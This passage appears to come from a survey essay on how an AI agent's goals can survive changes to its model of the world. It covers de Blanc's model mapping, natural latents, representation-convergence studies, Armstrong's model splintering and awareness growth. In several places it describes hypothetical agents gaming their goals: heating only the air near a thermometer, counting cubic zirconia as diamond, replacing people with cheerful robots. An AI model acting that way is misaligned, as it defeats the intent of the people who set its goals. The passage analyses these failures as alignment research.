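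Even so, a designer can detect a failed match, but de Blanc's search always returns some φ, even for two models with nothing in common, and U∘φ then gives every new state a number. A designer could tell the agent to stop if the total divergence is too high. This would catch many bad matches, but not the mirrored map of the corridor, whose divergence is as low as the correct map's.

### Fitting the reward again after each revision

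*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that changes its own list of object types while it acts. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees only pixels and receives a reward when it achieves a goal it has to work out for itself. A language model keeps notes in English and writes Python programs that pick out objects in the picture and predict both the effects of actions and the reward.

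The agent looks for gaps in its description by counting how often an action has each effect. Suppose "move right" has moved the player six times and done nothing four times. The games are deterministic, so the description must be missing something. If the agent sorts the cases by whether there was a wall to the right, it finds that the player moved in all six cases without a wall and in none of the four with one. Conflicting results can also mean that the agent has put two kinds of object, such as moving blocks and fixed walls, under one type and should split that type.

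The reward program refers to these objects. In one game it returns 1 when every answer cell has its required colour, so a new way of picking out answer cells could change what it measures. Courtis and colleagues let the language model rewrite the reward program along with the rest, instead of translating it with anything like φ. The new programs must reproduce every transition and reward recorded so far. An automatic check rejects any program that refers to the file containing this record, so a program can't pass by looking up the results.

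Past rewards can also show that the agent had the wrong goal. In one game, the agent expected a reward for filling three cups. It filled all three at once and received 0, so it noted that filling the cups was not how to win. The agent in the mirrored corridor has no similar way to discover its mistake, because it receives no score.

With GPT-5.5 as its language model, the agent completed 21 of the 25 public games. It scored 84.3 per cent on a scale that compares its number of actions with a human player's, up from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone. With Claude Opus 4.8 it scored 78.4 per cent, which fell to 58.2 per cent when Courtis and colleagues removed the part that tracks uncertain effects. An agent can therefore revise its list of objects during a task and still pursue the goal well, at least in deterministic games. The experiments don't measure how much rewriting the reward contributed.

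The record constrains the reward program only in situations the agent has met. Before the first success, every recorded reward is 0, so a program that always predicts 0 passes the test. After one success, "every answer cell has its required colour" fits the record, but so does the same rule with an added condition that happened to hold that time. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that matching the record doesn't guarantee that a program is right in states the agent hasn't visited.

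The method also relies on the kind of reward channel that de Blanc rejected. This is reasonable in a game because the reward defines success and the researchers had cut the agent off from the game's source code. A household robot has no game engine to return the true reward, so its owners would have to rate what it did. Their ratings would test a new reward program only in situations the owners had seen.

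## Concepts that different models of the world may share

If any good model of the world had to contain certain variables, an objective written in those variables would still apply after the model changed. A robot that rewrites its reward program would then depend less on its owners' ratings. Some researchers hope such variables exist, and a recent theorem gives conditions under which a variable in one model must also be present in another.

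### Diamonds, trees and ghosts

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, explains why the task is still hard. The programmers may be wrong about what carbon atoms are made of. Even if they are right, they may not know how to find carbon atoms inside the agent's model. AIXI, for example, considers every program that could predict its sensor readings, and there is no general rule for extracting the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program.

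The programmers could instead allow only models built from classical atoms, with every carbon atom labelled 6. The utility function would count the 6s bonded to four other 6s, so it would have a value in every model the agent could adopt. But the real world follows quantum physics, so the agent would have to explain the results of quantum experiments with classical atoms alone. The simplest explanation left might be that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do in practice.

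The problem could arise long before an agent discovers new physics. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane's wing as a wing and reason about atoms only when doing chemistry, so just finding a more efficient way to describe diamonds could disconnect its goal from its model.

John Wentworth described a similar difficulty with human values in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are latent variables in a model of the world, meaning that the model uses them to explain observations but nobody observes them directly. People care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. If an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds, the person will probably give a low rank to any world whose news shows mass graves, and the AI could conclude that the person wants killings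 kept out of the news rather than prevented.

An AI that uses a person's own model of the world will share that model's mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables the person cares about. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model has nothing that corresponds to "ghost". The concept of a tree is more likely to be shared, because examining one tree tells you a lot about others. Even an alien with a very different model would therefore have a reason to group trees together.

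### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable in someone's model.

**Mediation** means that once you know Λ, learning either part gives you no more information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

**Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

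A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. You can estimate it accurately from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the exact movements of those in a distant portion.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. If both variables satisfy mediation and Alice's also satisfies redundancy, the theorem implies that Bob's variable determines Alice's.

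In the proof, we fix the value of Λ_B. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ_A, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows only one value of Λ_A, so Λ_A = g(Λ_B) for some function g.

If Alice's utility function is U(Λ_A), Bob can use his model to calculate it as U(g(Λ_B)). The function g serves the same purpose as de Blanc's map between models, but it has to match only the variable that the goal depends on, and it gives that variable's exact value.

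Alice can't get this guarantee from a weaker condition. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once he knows X₁. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, she must be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form:

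H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_M + ε₁ + ε₂

The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's variable when you know Bob's. On the right, ε_M measures how dependent the parts remain when you know Bob's variable, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, respectively.

Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Alice draws a coin and flips it in two batches of ten. Her latent variable is the type of coin, and the batches are independent given the type. She starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the type, and one batch reduces this to an average of 0.0027 bits. Bob models the same flips with his own latent variable. If the batches are exactly independent given his variable, knowing it leaves at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about the type. This is true whether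 his variable is the type of coin, the factory that made it or something else.

If each part is a single flip instead of a batch, one part leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty and the limit rises to 0.94, which is almost no guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, they note that any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias, but they expect a much better error limit from splitting the rolls into two batches of 500.

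In their worked example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The variable is whether most flips in the first batch are heads. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this variable, so the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

The majority result is not a natural latent, however, because it doesn't make the batches independent. If one batch is 90 per cent heads, the other probably is too, which you couldn't tell from the majority result alone. The exact bias does make the batches independent, but nobody can recover it from a batch. For a nearly fair coin, 1,000 flips give the bias to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover, but the batches still share information about the digits lost in rounding.

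### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the observed parts. This seriously limits its use for an agent that changes its model, because agents often change models when the old one has predicted badly. Classical and quantum physics make nearly the same predictions about a warm gas, so a goal about the gas's temperature should carry over. Their predictions differ for copper near absolute zero, where the classical formula for temperature gave the wrong answer. In de Blanc's corridor, the old and new models have different numbers of steps between the ends, so the theorem doesn't apply to the corridor as a whole.

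The theorem also doesn't help when an engineer replaces a robot's sensors, unless the old and new models both predict some common set of observations. For example, the engineer could have both models predict the positions of the same boxes.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same parts. If the parts could be any variables, Miller's problem about rainy and Minnesotan weather would return. Wentworth and Lorell usually think of the parts as separated in space or time, which is less arbitrary, although the mathematics doesn't require it.

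A natural latent may not exist. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time and show the same face in three-quarters of throws. The only variable you can work out with certainty from either coin alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the coins tend to match. Alice and Bob could then use different variables, with no guarantee that either's can be translated into the other's.

The theorem shows that a translation is possible, but even when the function g exists, solving the pointers problem also requires finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate must do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

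### Evidence from neural networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they found each item's nearest neighbours in each network's embeddings and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. On a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also agreed more closely with vision models.

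Huh and colleagues noted that networks with different sensors may never reach identical representations. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one text model to another, rather than only measuring their similarity. Their system, vec2vec, learned from a million embeddings from each model. The two sets came from different texts, so there were no matching pairs. Training rewarded translations that looked like real embeddings from the other model, stayed close to the original when translated back, and preserved the similarities between texts.

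They then checked whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the thousands of others in the test batch:

| Test | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Texts like those used in training, models with different base networks | 82–100% |
| Medical records, models with different base networks | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text | 0–72% |

Guessing would be right about once in 8,000 attempts, so even 1 per cent is far above chance. Like de Blanc's search, vec2vec matches two models using only their structure, but on a much larger scale. Language is evidently irregular enough to avoid the ambiguity of the mirrored corridor. But training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The low scores on medical records also show that a translation that works well on familiar material can fail on new material,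 where an agent with a new model would most need it.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how much similarity remained.

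Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a measure that compares the similarities among all the items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

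Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even the shared neighbours show only rough agreement. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but 0.8 per cent in one of 15 million. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still shared 35 to 62 per cent in the larger collections. In a small collection, both kinds of model may match a picture of a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose and the language model with a caption about the same make of car.

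The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. Images and text therefore seem to produce similar broad categories but different arrangements within them. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both critiques. They show that adding items while keeping the number of neighbours at ten restricts the comparison to ever smaller distances, which explains at least part of the fall. They also found that correcting for chance can remove a real trend when the comparison searches for the best pair of layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, corrected CKA still showed a trend with language-model size. They consider global convergence an open question.

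*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links joining all the items in each model. The links matched more closely between better models, but their lengths matched much less. The matching links are weak evidence that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods, because Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the neighbour comparison.

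Some of the similarity comes from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks haven't learned any concepts, so a high score alone is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. The evidence for shared broad categories looks strong, but it is weak for shared fine detail between images and text.

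Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, ran the experiment closest to an agent changing its model. They trained networks, each with a different vision system, to predict the results of actions in five simulated environments. Networks with transformer-based vision systems generally became more alike during training. For several pairs, the researchers could join layers from the two networks with a small trained adapter and still plan successfully.

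The network with an older vision design, ResNet, did not learn variables similar to the others'. Its planner succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 90 per cent for the reference network. This difference doesn't contradict the theorem about natural latents, which covers only models that make the same predictions. Li and colleagues changed the vision system but not the body or its actions, so their results don't show whether a robot with wheels and one with legs would learn similar variables.

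None of these similarity scores directly tests whether an objective would survive. A neighbour list depends on everything a network represents, whereas an objective may need only one variable. Two networks could both represent the amount of diamond accurately and still have mostly different neighbour lists. Networks with similar lists could also both fail to represent the detail that the objective depends on.

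### Shared variables and valued ones

People often value things that are not natural latents. Someone may treasure the ring their grandmother wore and not care about a perfect copy. You can recover the metal and style of either ring from almost any part of it, so other models are likely to include those variables, but nothing in the rings shows which one she wore. A model could predict exactly how both rings look and behave without representing that difference. Records and memories could identify the right ring, but only if the model includes them.

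A shared variable can also have more than one meaning. Suppose two networks each contain a variable that is high for every picture of a horse in their training data. The variable could represent only horses, or both horses and zebras. If the data include no zebras, comparing the networks won't show which. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis of convergence needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how the system uses the representation in a task.

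An agent that acts on a shared variable may also stop it from being natural. Air in a closed room settles to roughly one temperature, which you can measure anywhere. If an agent tries to raise the reading by heating only the air around the thermometer, different parts of the room will have different temperatures. No single temperature can then satisfy redundancy, and the guarantee of a translation no longer applies.

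A small average error gives limited protection for the same reason. In the example with two types of coin, 0.0054 bits of uncertainty could mean that Bob's variable identifies the type with certainty in 99.5 per cent of cases and is useless in the rest. This would hardly matter to someone predicting ordinary flips, but if the translation overvalues the rare cases, an agent could seek them out, as it could with de Blanc's map.

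The agent's body affects which variables are useful. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as a bat's world of echoes. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that what an organism can do shapes what it perceives. Warren's stairs are an example, because short and tall people differed in which ones they could climb.

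"Foot" may be a natural latent for one class of robots and not for a wider one. Suppose two models record whether each part of a robot has a rubber pad and whether it touches the ground. Among ordinary legged robots, assume that the feet have pads and touch the ground, and that no other parts do either. "Foot" then satisfies both conditions exactly, because each observation reveals it and it explains why the two always match. The table adds some wheeled robots:

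| Part | Share of all parts | Has a pad | Touches the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | 40% | yes | yes |
| Wheel | 20% | no | yes |
| Anything else | 40% | no | no |

One model could now define "foot" as a part with a pad, and another could define it as a part that touches the ground. Both variables still satisfy mediation, but neither satisfies redundancy. A part that touches the ground may or may not have a pad, and a part without a pad may or may not touch the ground. Knowing either variable leaves an average of 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the other, so neither model can reliably translate the other's "foot".

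The front-feet reward gives a parked Go2-W, which stands on wheels, full points if "foot" means a part with a pad, but no points if it means whatever part touches the ground. Data from legged robots without wheels can't show which definition the engineer intended, because both definitions pick out the same parts on those robots.

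## Extending a goal when one of its categories splits

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term model splintering for cases like this, in which features that always occurred together stop doing so and the old goal doesn't specify which one mattered. *"Generalised" models* gives the human example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could be loyal to all three causes while Yugoslavia remained united. After Croatia declared independence in 1991, this person had to choose between them, and even very strong loyalties might not have settled the choice.

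In searching for a map between two corridors, De Blanc assumed that one translation was better than the rest. But when a category splits, several translations may fit the old goal equally well.

### Several rewards that fit the same past

Armstrong treats a model as a set of features, a set of environments where the model is valid, and a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A refined model covers the same environments at least as well, usually with more features. Let q be the map that turns a new description into the old one by leaving out the added detail. A new reward R* is an acceptable extension of the old reward R if

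R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every environment e within the old model's range.

Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a robot sorts "rubes" (red, smooth, dark cubes) from "bleggs" (blue, furred eggs that glow). Suppose the robot gets one point per rube and at first records only colour. Once it also records shape, texture and glow, it could count red things or smooth things and get the same total. The total would also be the same if it gave one point for a cube, half a point for smoothness and half a point for darkness, and subtracted one point for redness.

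| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The rule in the last column scores every ordinary object correctly but gets colour backwards. An agent maximising it would paint its cubes blue, because a blue cube scores twice as much as a rube.

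Armstrong says a reward has splintered when several simple extensions of it fit the old cases but clearly disagree about new ones. Without the simplicity requirement, every reward would splinter at once, since "count red objects" and "count red objects except that one" both fit the old cases. He admits that "simple" and "clearly" are loose terms and treats splintering as a matter of degree. Learning finer distinctions doesn't always splinter a reward. If the robot learns to tell red from reddish-purple, but all rubes are one or the other and all bleggs are shades of blue, the extensions still agree.

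Revising a model in stages can hide a split. Suppose all the red objects in training were cubes, and the robot recorded only colour. It then moves to a place with red eggs and keeps counting red objects. When it later starts recording shape, "count red" looks like the obvious continuation, although the training data fit "count cubes" equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends looking for splintering by comparing each new model directly with a model of the training environment, rather than with earlier extensions of the reward.

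### What an average leaves undecided

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that makes the size of the gap easy to calculate. It gives values to propositions, and the value of a proposition is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose an agent values each carbon atom it adds to a diamond at 10, and then learns that carbon has two stable isotopes. About 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12 and about 1 per cent is carbon-13. If a and b are the values of adding one atom of each, the old value requires only that

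0.99a + 0.01b = 10.

The pairs (10, 10), (0, 1000) and (11, −89) all satisfy this, though the last would make the agent avoid carbon-13. When a category splits into n kinds, n − 1 of the new values are free. The rarer a kind is, the less the old value restricts its new value. Here, lowering a by 1 raises b by 99.

The three pairs agree about natural carbon but not about purified isotopes:

| Material | (10, 10) | (0, 1000) | (11, −89) | Lowest | Average |
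|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural carbon | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pure carbon-12 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Pure carbon-13 | 10 | 1,000 | −89 | −89 | 307 |

This is harmless for an agent that only predicts what it will find. But an agent that acts can change the proportions, so the choice of pair determines what it makes.

We could require the average value of an atom of diamond to stay at 10 whatever the proportions of the isotopes. Then pa + (1 − p)b must equal 10 for every p, so a and b must both be 10. De Blanc's method gives the same answer if its map sends both isotopes to the old "carbon". But this requirement assumes an answer to the open question of whether the difference between the isotopes matters.

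### Values without a list of basic states

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a common view of utility functions, which he calls reductive utility. In this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration, such as the position of every particle, and the utility function gives each world a number. If the agent cares about beauty, the function has to detect beauty from a description of particles. When the theory of physics changes, someone has to rewrite that part of the function.

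Demski prefers to start from events that the agent can think about, using axioms that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent values these events directly, so tables have the same standing as quarks. The theory doesn't need "worlds", meaning events so specific that nothing could be added to them, and its axioms assume that every event can be divided further.

This removes one cause of ontological crises. An agent can keep valuing diamond at 10 while it changes its mind about what carbon is made of, because the 10 never depended on a list of particle configurations. The approach also allows some goals that no program could evaluate from a world's full history. In Demski's example, pushing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. After any number of days without a push, a program still can't tell from the record whether one will come. An agent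 that works with expectations needs only a probability. If it assigns probability 0.7 to eventually pushing the button, its situation is worth 4.

However, both (10, 10) and (0, 1000) obey the averaging rule, so the approach doesn't determine which to use. In a review posted below Demski's essay, the reviewer agrees that the problem of ontology is real but finds only "some hint of a solution" in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The reviewer thinks a full solution would specify the language in which an agent builds its propositions and how it revises their values as it learns.

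An ideal agent in this framework already has a value for every finer event, so it would not need new values when isotopes were discovered, but a real agent that has never thought of carbon-13 has no value for it.

### How beliefs extend to new possibilities

Economists have studied how someone should respond to becoming aware of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian learning only rules possibilities out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models the opposite process, in which possibilities are added. For example, Columbus could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but could not list a new continent among the outcomes.

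In their model, a state specifies what each available act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

Karni and Vierø's axioms imply that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when someone learns of a new one. Suppose a prospector thinks a stone is diamond with probability 0.6 and quartz with probability 0.4, then hears of a third mineral and gives it probability 0.2. Diamond falls to 0.48 and quartz to 0.32, which is still a ratio of three to two. The theory doesn't determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a starting probability either.

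The theory determines less about values. One axiom requires people to rank gambles over the old prizes as they did before, so the old utility function carries over. It gains a number for each new prize, but nothing determines that number. The theorems also don't cover a prize that splits. A new act divides states but not prizes. If two kinds of diamond replace "diamond" on the list of prizes, the axiom no longer covers "diamond", because it applies only to prizes on both the old and new lists.

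Splitting a category causes trouble even for beliefs, as in this case, similar to one the philosopher Anna Mahtani raised. You believe that a landlord and one tenant, Bob, live in a flat. You hear someone singing in the shower there, and you give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then you realize there may be a second tenant, and you give that person 0.2. If Bob and the landlord stay equally likely, each gets 0.4, and the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6. If "a tenant" and "the landlord" stay equally likely, Bob falls to 0.3. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" used to be the same possibility, so your old beliefs don't determine which ratio to keep.

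Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two stages, in which people first revise the set of possibilities they are aware of and only then extend their beliefs to the revised set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because it can treat growing awareness as a refinement of possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, conclude that no general rule connects beliefs before and after awareness grows. They think the ratio between two propositions' probabilities should stay the same when the new possibility is not evidence about either proposition.

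Steele and Stefánsson take people's basic values as given but propose a rule for preferences. If you predict that greater awareness alone would reverse one of your preferences, you should reverse it now. Otherwise you might pay to stop your better-informed self from choosing freely. The rule can't help an agent that discovers isotopes unexpectedly. Karni and Vierø (2016) let people assign a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. That could make an agent suitably wary of surprises, but it wouldn't determine how much the agent should value carbon-13.

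### Splits that leave the goal intact

Many splits do not damage the goal. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) sorts changes of model by how hard they are to handle. The easiest are changes in level of detail (granularity), where a "bridge law" links the old term to a new one, as physics links heat to the motion of molecules.

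Multiple realisability, where one category corresponds to several at a finer level, is harder. Pain, for example, may correspond to different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. Even two people with burns may have different brain activity, and an agent should still recognise that both are in pain. It is reasonable to value these states equally, because what people care about is present in each. But the agent may not know about all of them. If it identifies blue eyes by one combination of genes, it will miss people who have blue eyes through another.

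A goal is hardest to extend between theories whose concepts don't correspond, as with mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's. Pärnpuu thinks an agent would need some understanding of both theories to translate a goal from one to the other.

Sometimes the new model just covers more of the world. An agent that drives people to work shouldn't give up when it learns how large the universe is and how little one journey matters in it. But a program that learns about punctuation should use what it learns, since a question mark can change the meaning of a sentence. To tell these cases apart, Pärnpuu suggests comparing the agent's success rate under the old and new models and keeping the better one. This is risky because a looser category is easier to satisfy. For example, a diamond-making agent would succeed far more often if it began to count cubic zirconia as diamond.

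### Four policies and their costs

An agent could keep its old ontology for valuing and use the new one only for predicting. It would forecast with quantum physics, translate each forecast into atoms and apply its original utility function. Nobody would have to rewrite the goal, but the agent would still need the translation. The old ontology also has no terms for the new distinction, so both isotopes would count as carbon. The goal would keep any errors in the old model, such as the wrong temperature that the classical formula gives for cold copper.

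Giving the parts equal value is simple, and it keeps the category's value the same whatever the mix of parts. But it fails when the difference between the parts matters. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and ends up replacing people with humanoid robots. The training data contained no robots, so being human never affected the reward. Valuing cheerful people and cheerful-looking robots equally would permit the replacement.

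A cautious agent could score each option under every candidate extension and choose the option whose worst score is highest. Researchers have proposed this for inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In the isotope table, the cautious choice is natural carbon. Averaging the candidates would favour pure carbon-13 instead, because one extreme candidate outweighs the other two. Armstrong adds that the agent could treat the splintering of its reward as a signal to become more conservative.

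A cautious agent that considers every pair satisfying the averaging equation can never use any mixture except the natural one, because any other could be arbitrarily bad. Armstrong also considers penalising situations that were improbable under the old model, but acknowledges that this is probably too restrictive. For example, if the model records the date, every day after training looks abnormal. Caution also depends on which candidates the agent considers, and an agent that overlooks the right one gets no warning.

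The remaining policy is to ask people. Their answers are slow and expensive, so Armstrong suggests asking when the candidates disagree. This works well if people know what they want and have only failed to spell it out. For example, anyone asked about Popov and colleagues' robot arm, which flipped a brick over, could have said that it hadn't lifted the brick. Asking works less well if people's own category has split, because their answer may then depend on the wording of the question.

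For most practical agents, the best combination seems to be acting cautiously and then asking people. While it waits for an answer, the agent keeps to options on which the candidate extensions of the goal agree, and it needs people only for choices that the old goal leaves open.

### People whose own categories split

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that people face the same problem. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, with a utility function defined over everyday objects. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The new model no longer supplies the coins that the function takes as input, so the robot crashes.

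People can study physics and still act on their values. Dai thinks this is because they keep their everyday ontology, in which the self, other people and lifeless matter are basic, and use physics only to improve particular predictions. They never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. This policy of valuing in the old ontology and predicting in the new one has served people well, but Dai doubts that it would still work in a future with many copies of one mind, or with minds that merge into groups. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists.

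Losing a religious faith is a common example of an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God and still wants to help the poor, though she now needs a different reason. Helping the poor had both followed scripture and helped people, whereas going to church on Sundays had mainly followed scripture and may now lose its point. Dai doubts that losing faith is an ontological crisis, and thinks that even if it is one, it is not very severe, because the new worldview still contains the self, other people and ordinary objects.

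*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues, more optimistically, that people get through such crises remarkably well because their utility functions are imperfect and their sense of self is fragile. Loose goals probably do make it easier to carry on after a change of worldview. But people can get through a crisis by acquiring new goals, which a designer who wants a machine to keep its original goal would count as a failure.

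### Walking to the door on wheels

Suppose an engineer tells a legged robot to walk to the door, then fits it with wheels. Every trip to the door so far has been a walk, so in the averaging formula walking has a share of 1 and rolling has a share of 0. If the trip was worth 10, walking is worth 10 and rolling could be worth anything. In the carbon example, the old goal did restrict the value of carbon-13, though only loosely.

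Whether the robot should roll or walk depends on why the engineer wanted the trip. It should roll if it is delivering a parcel, but rolling defeats the purpose if the engineer is testing a repaired knee. A robot that can lock its wheels and step could walk until someone explains the purpose, though this would make a delivery slower. If wheels have replaced its legs, it can't walk and has to ask what the trip is for.
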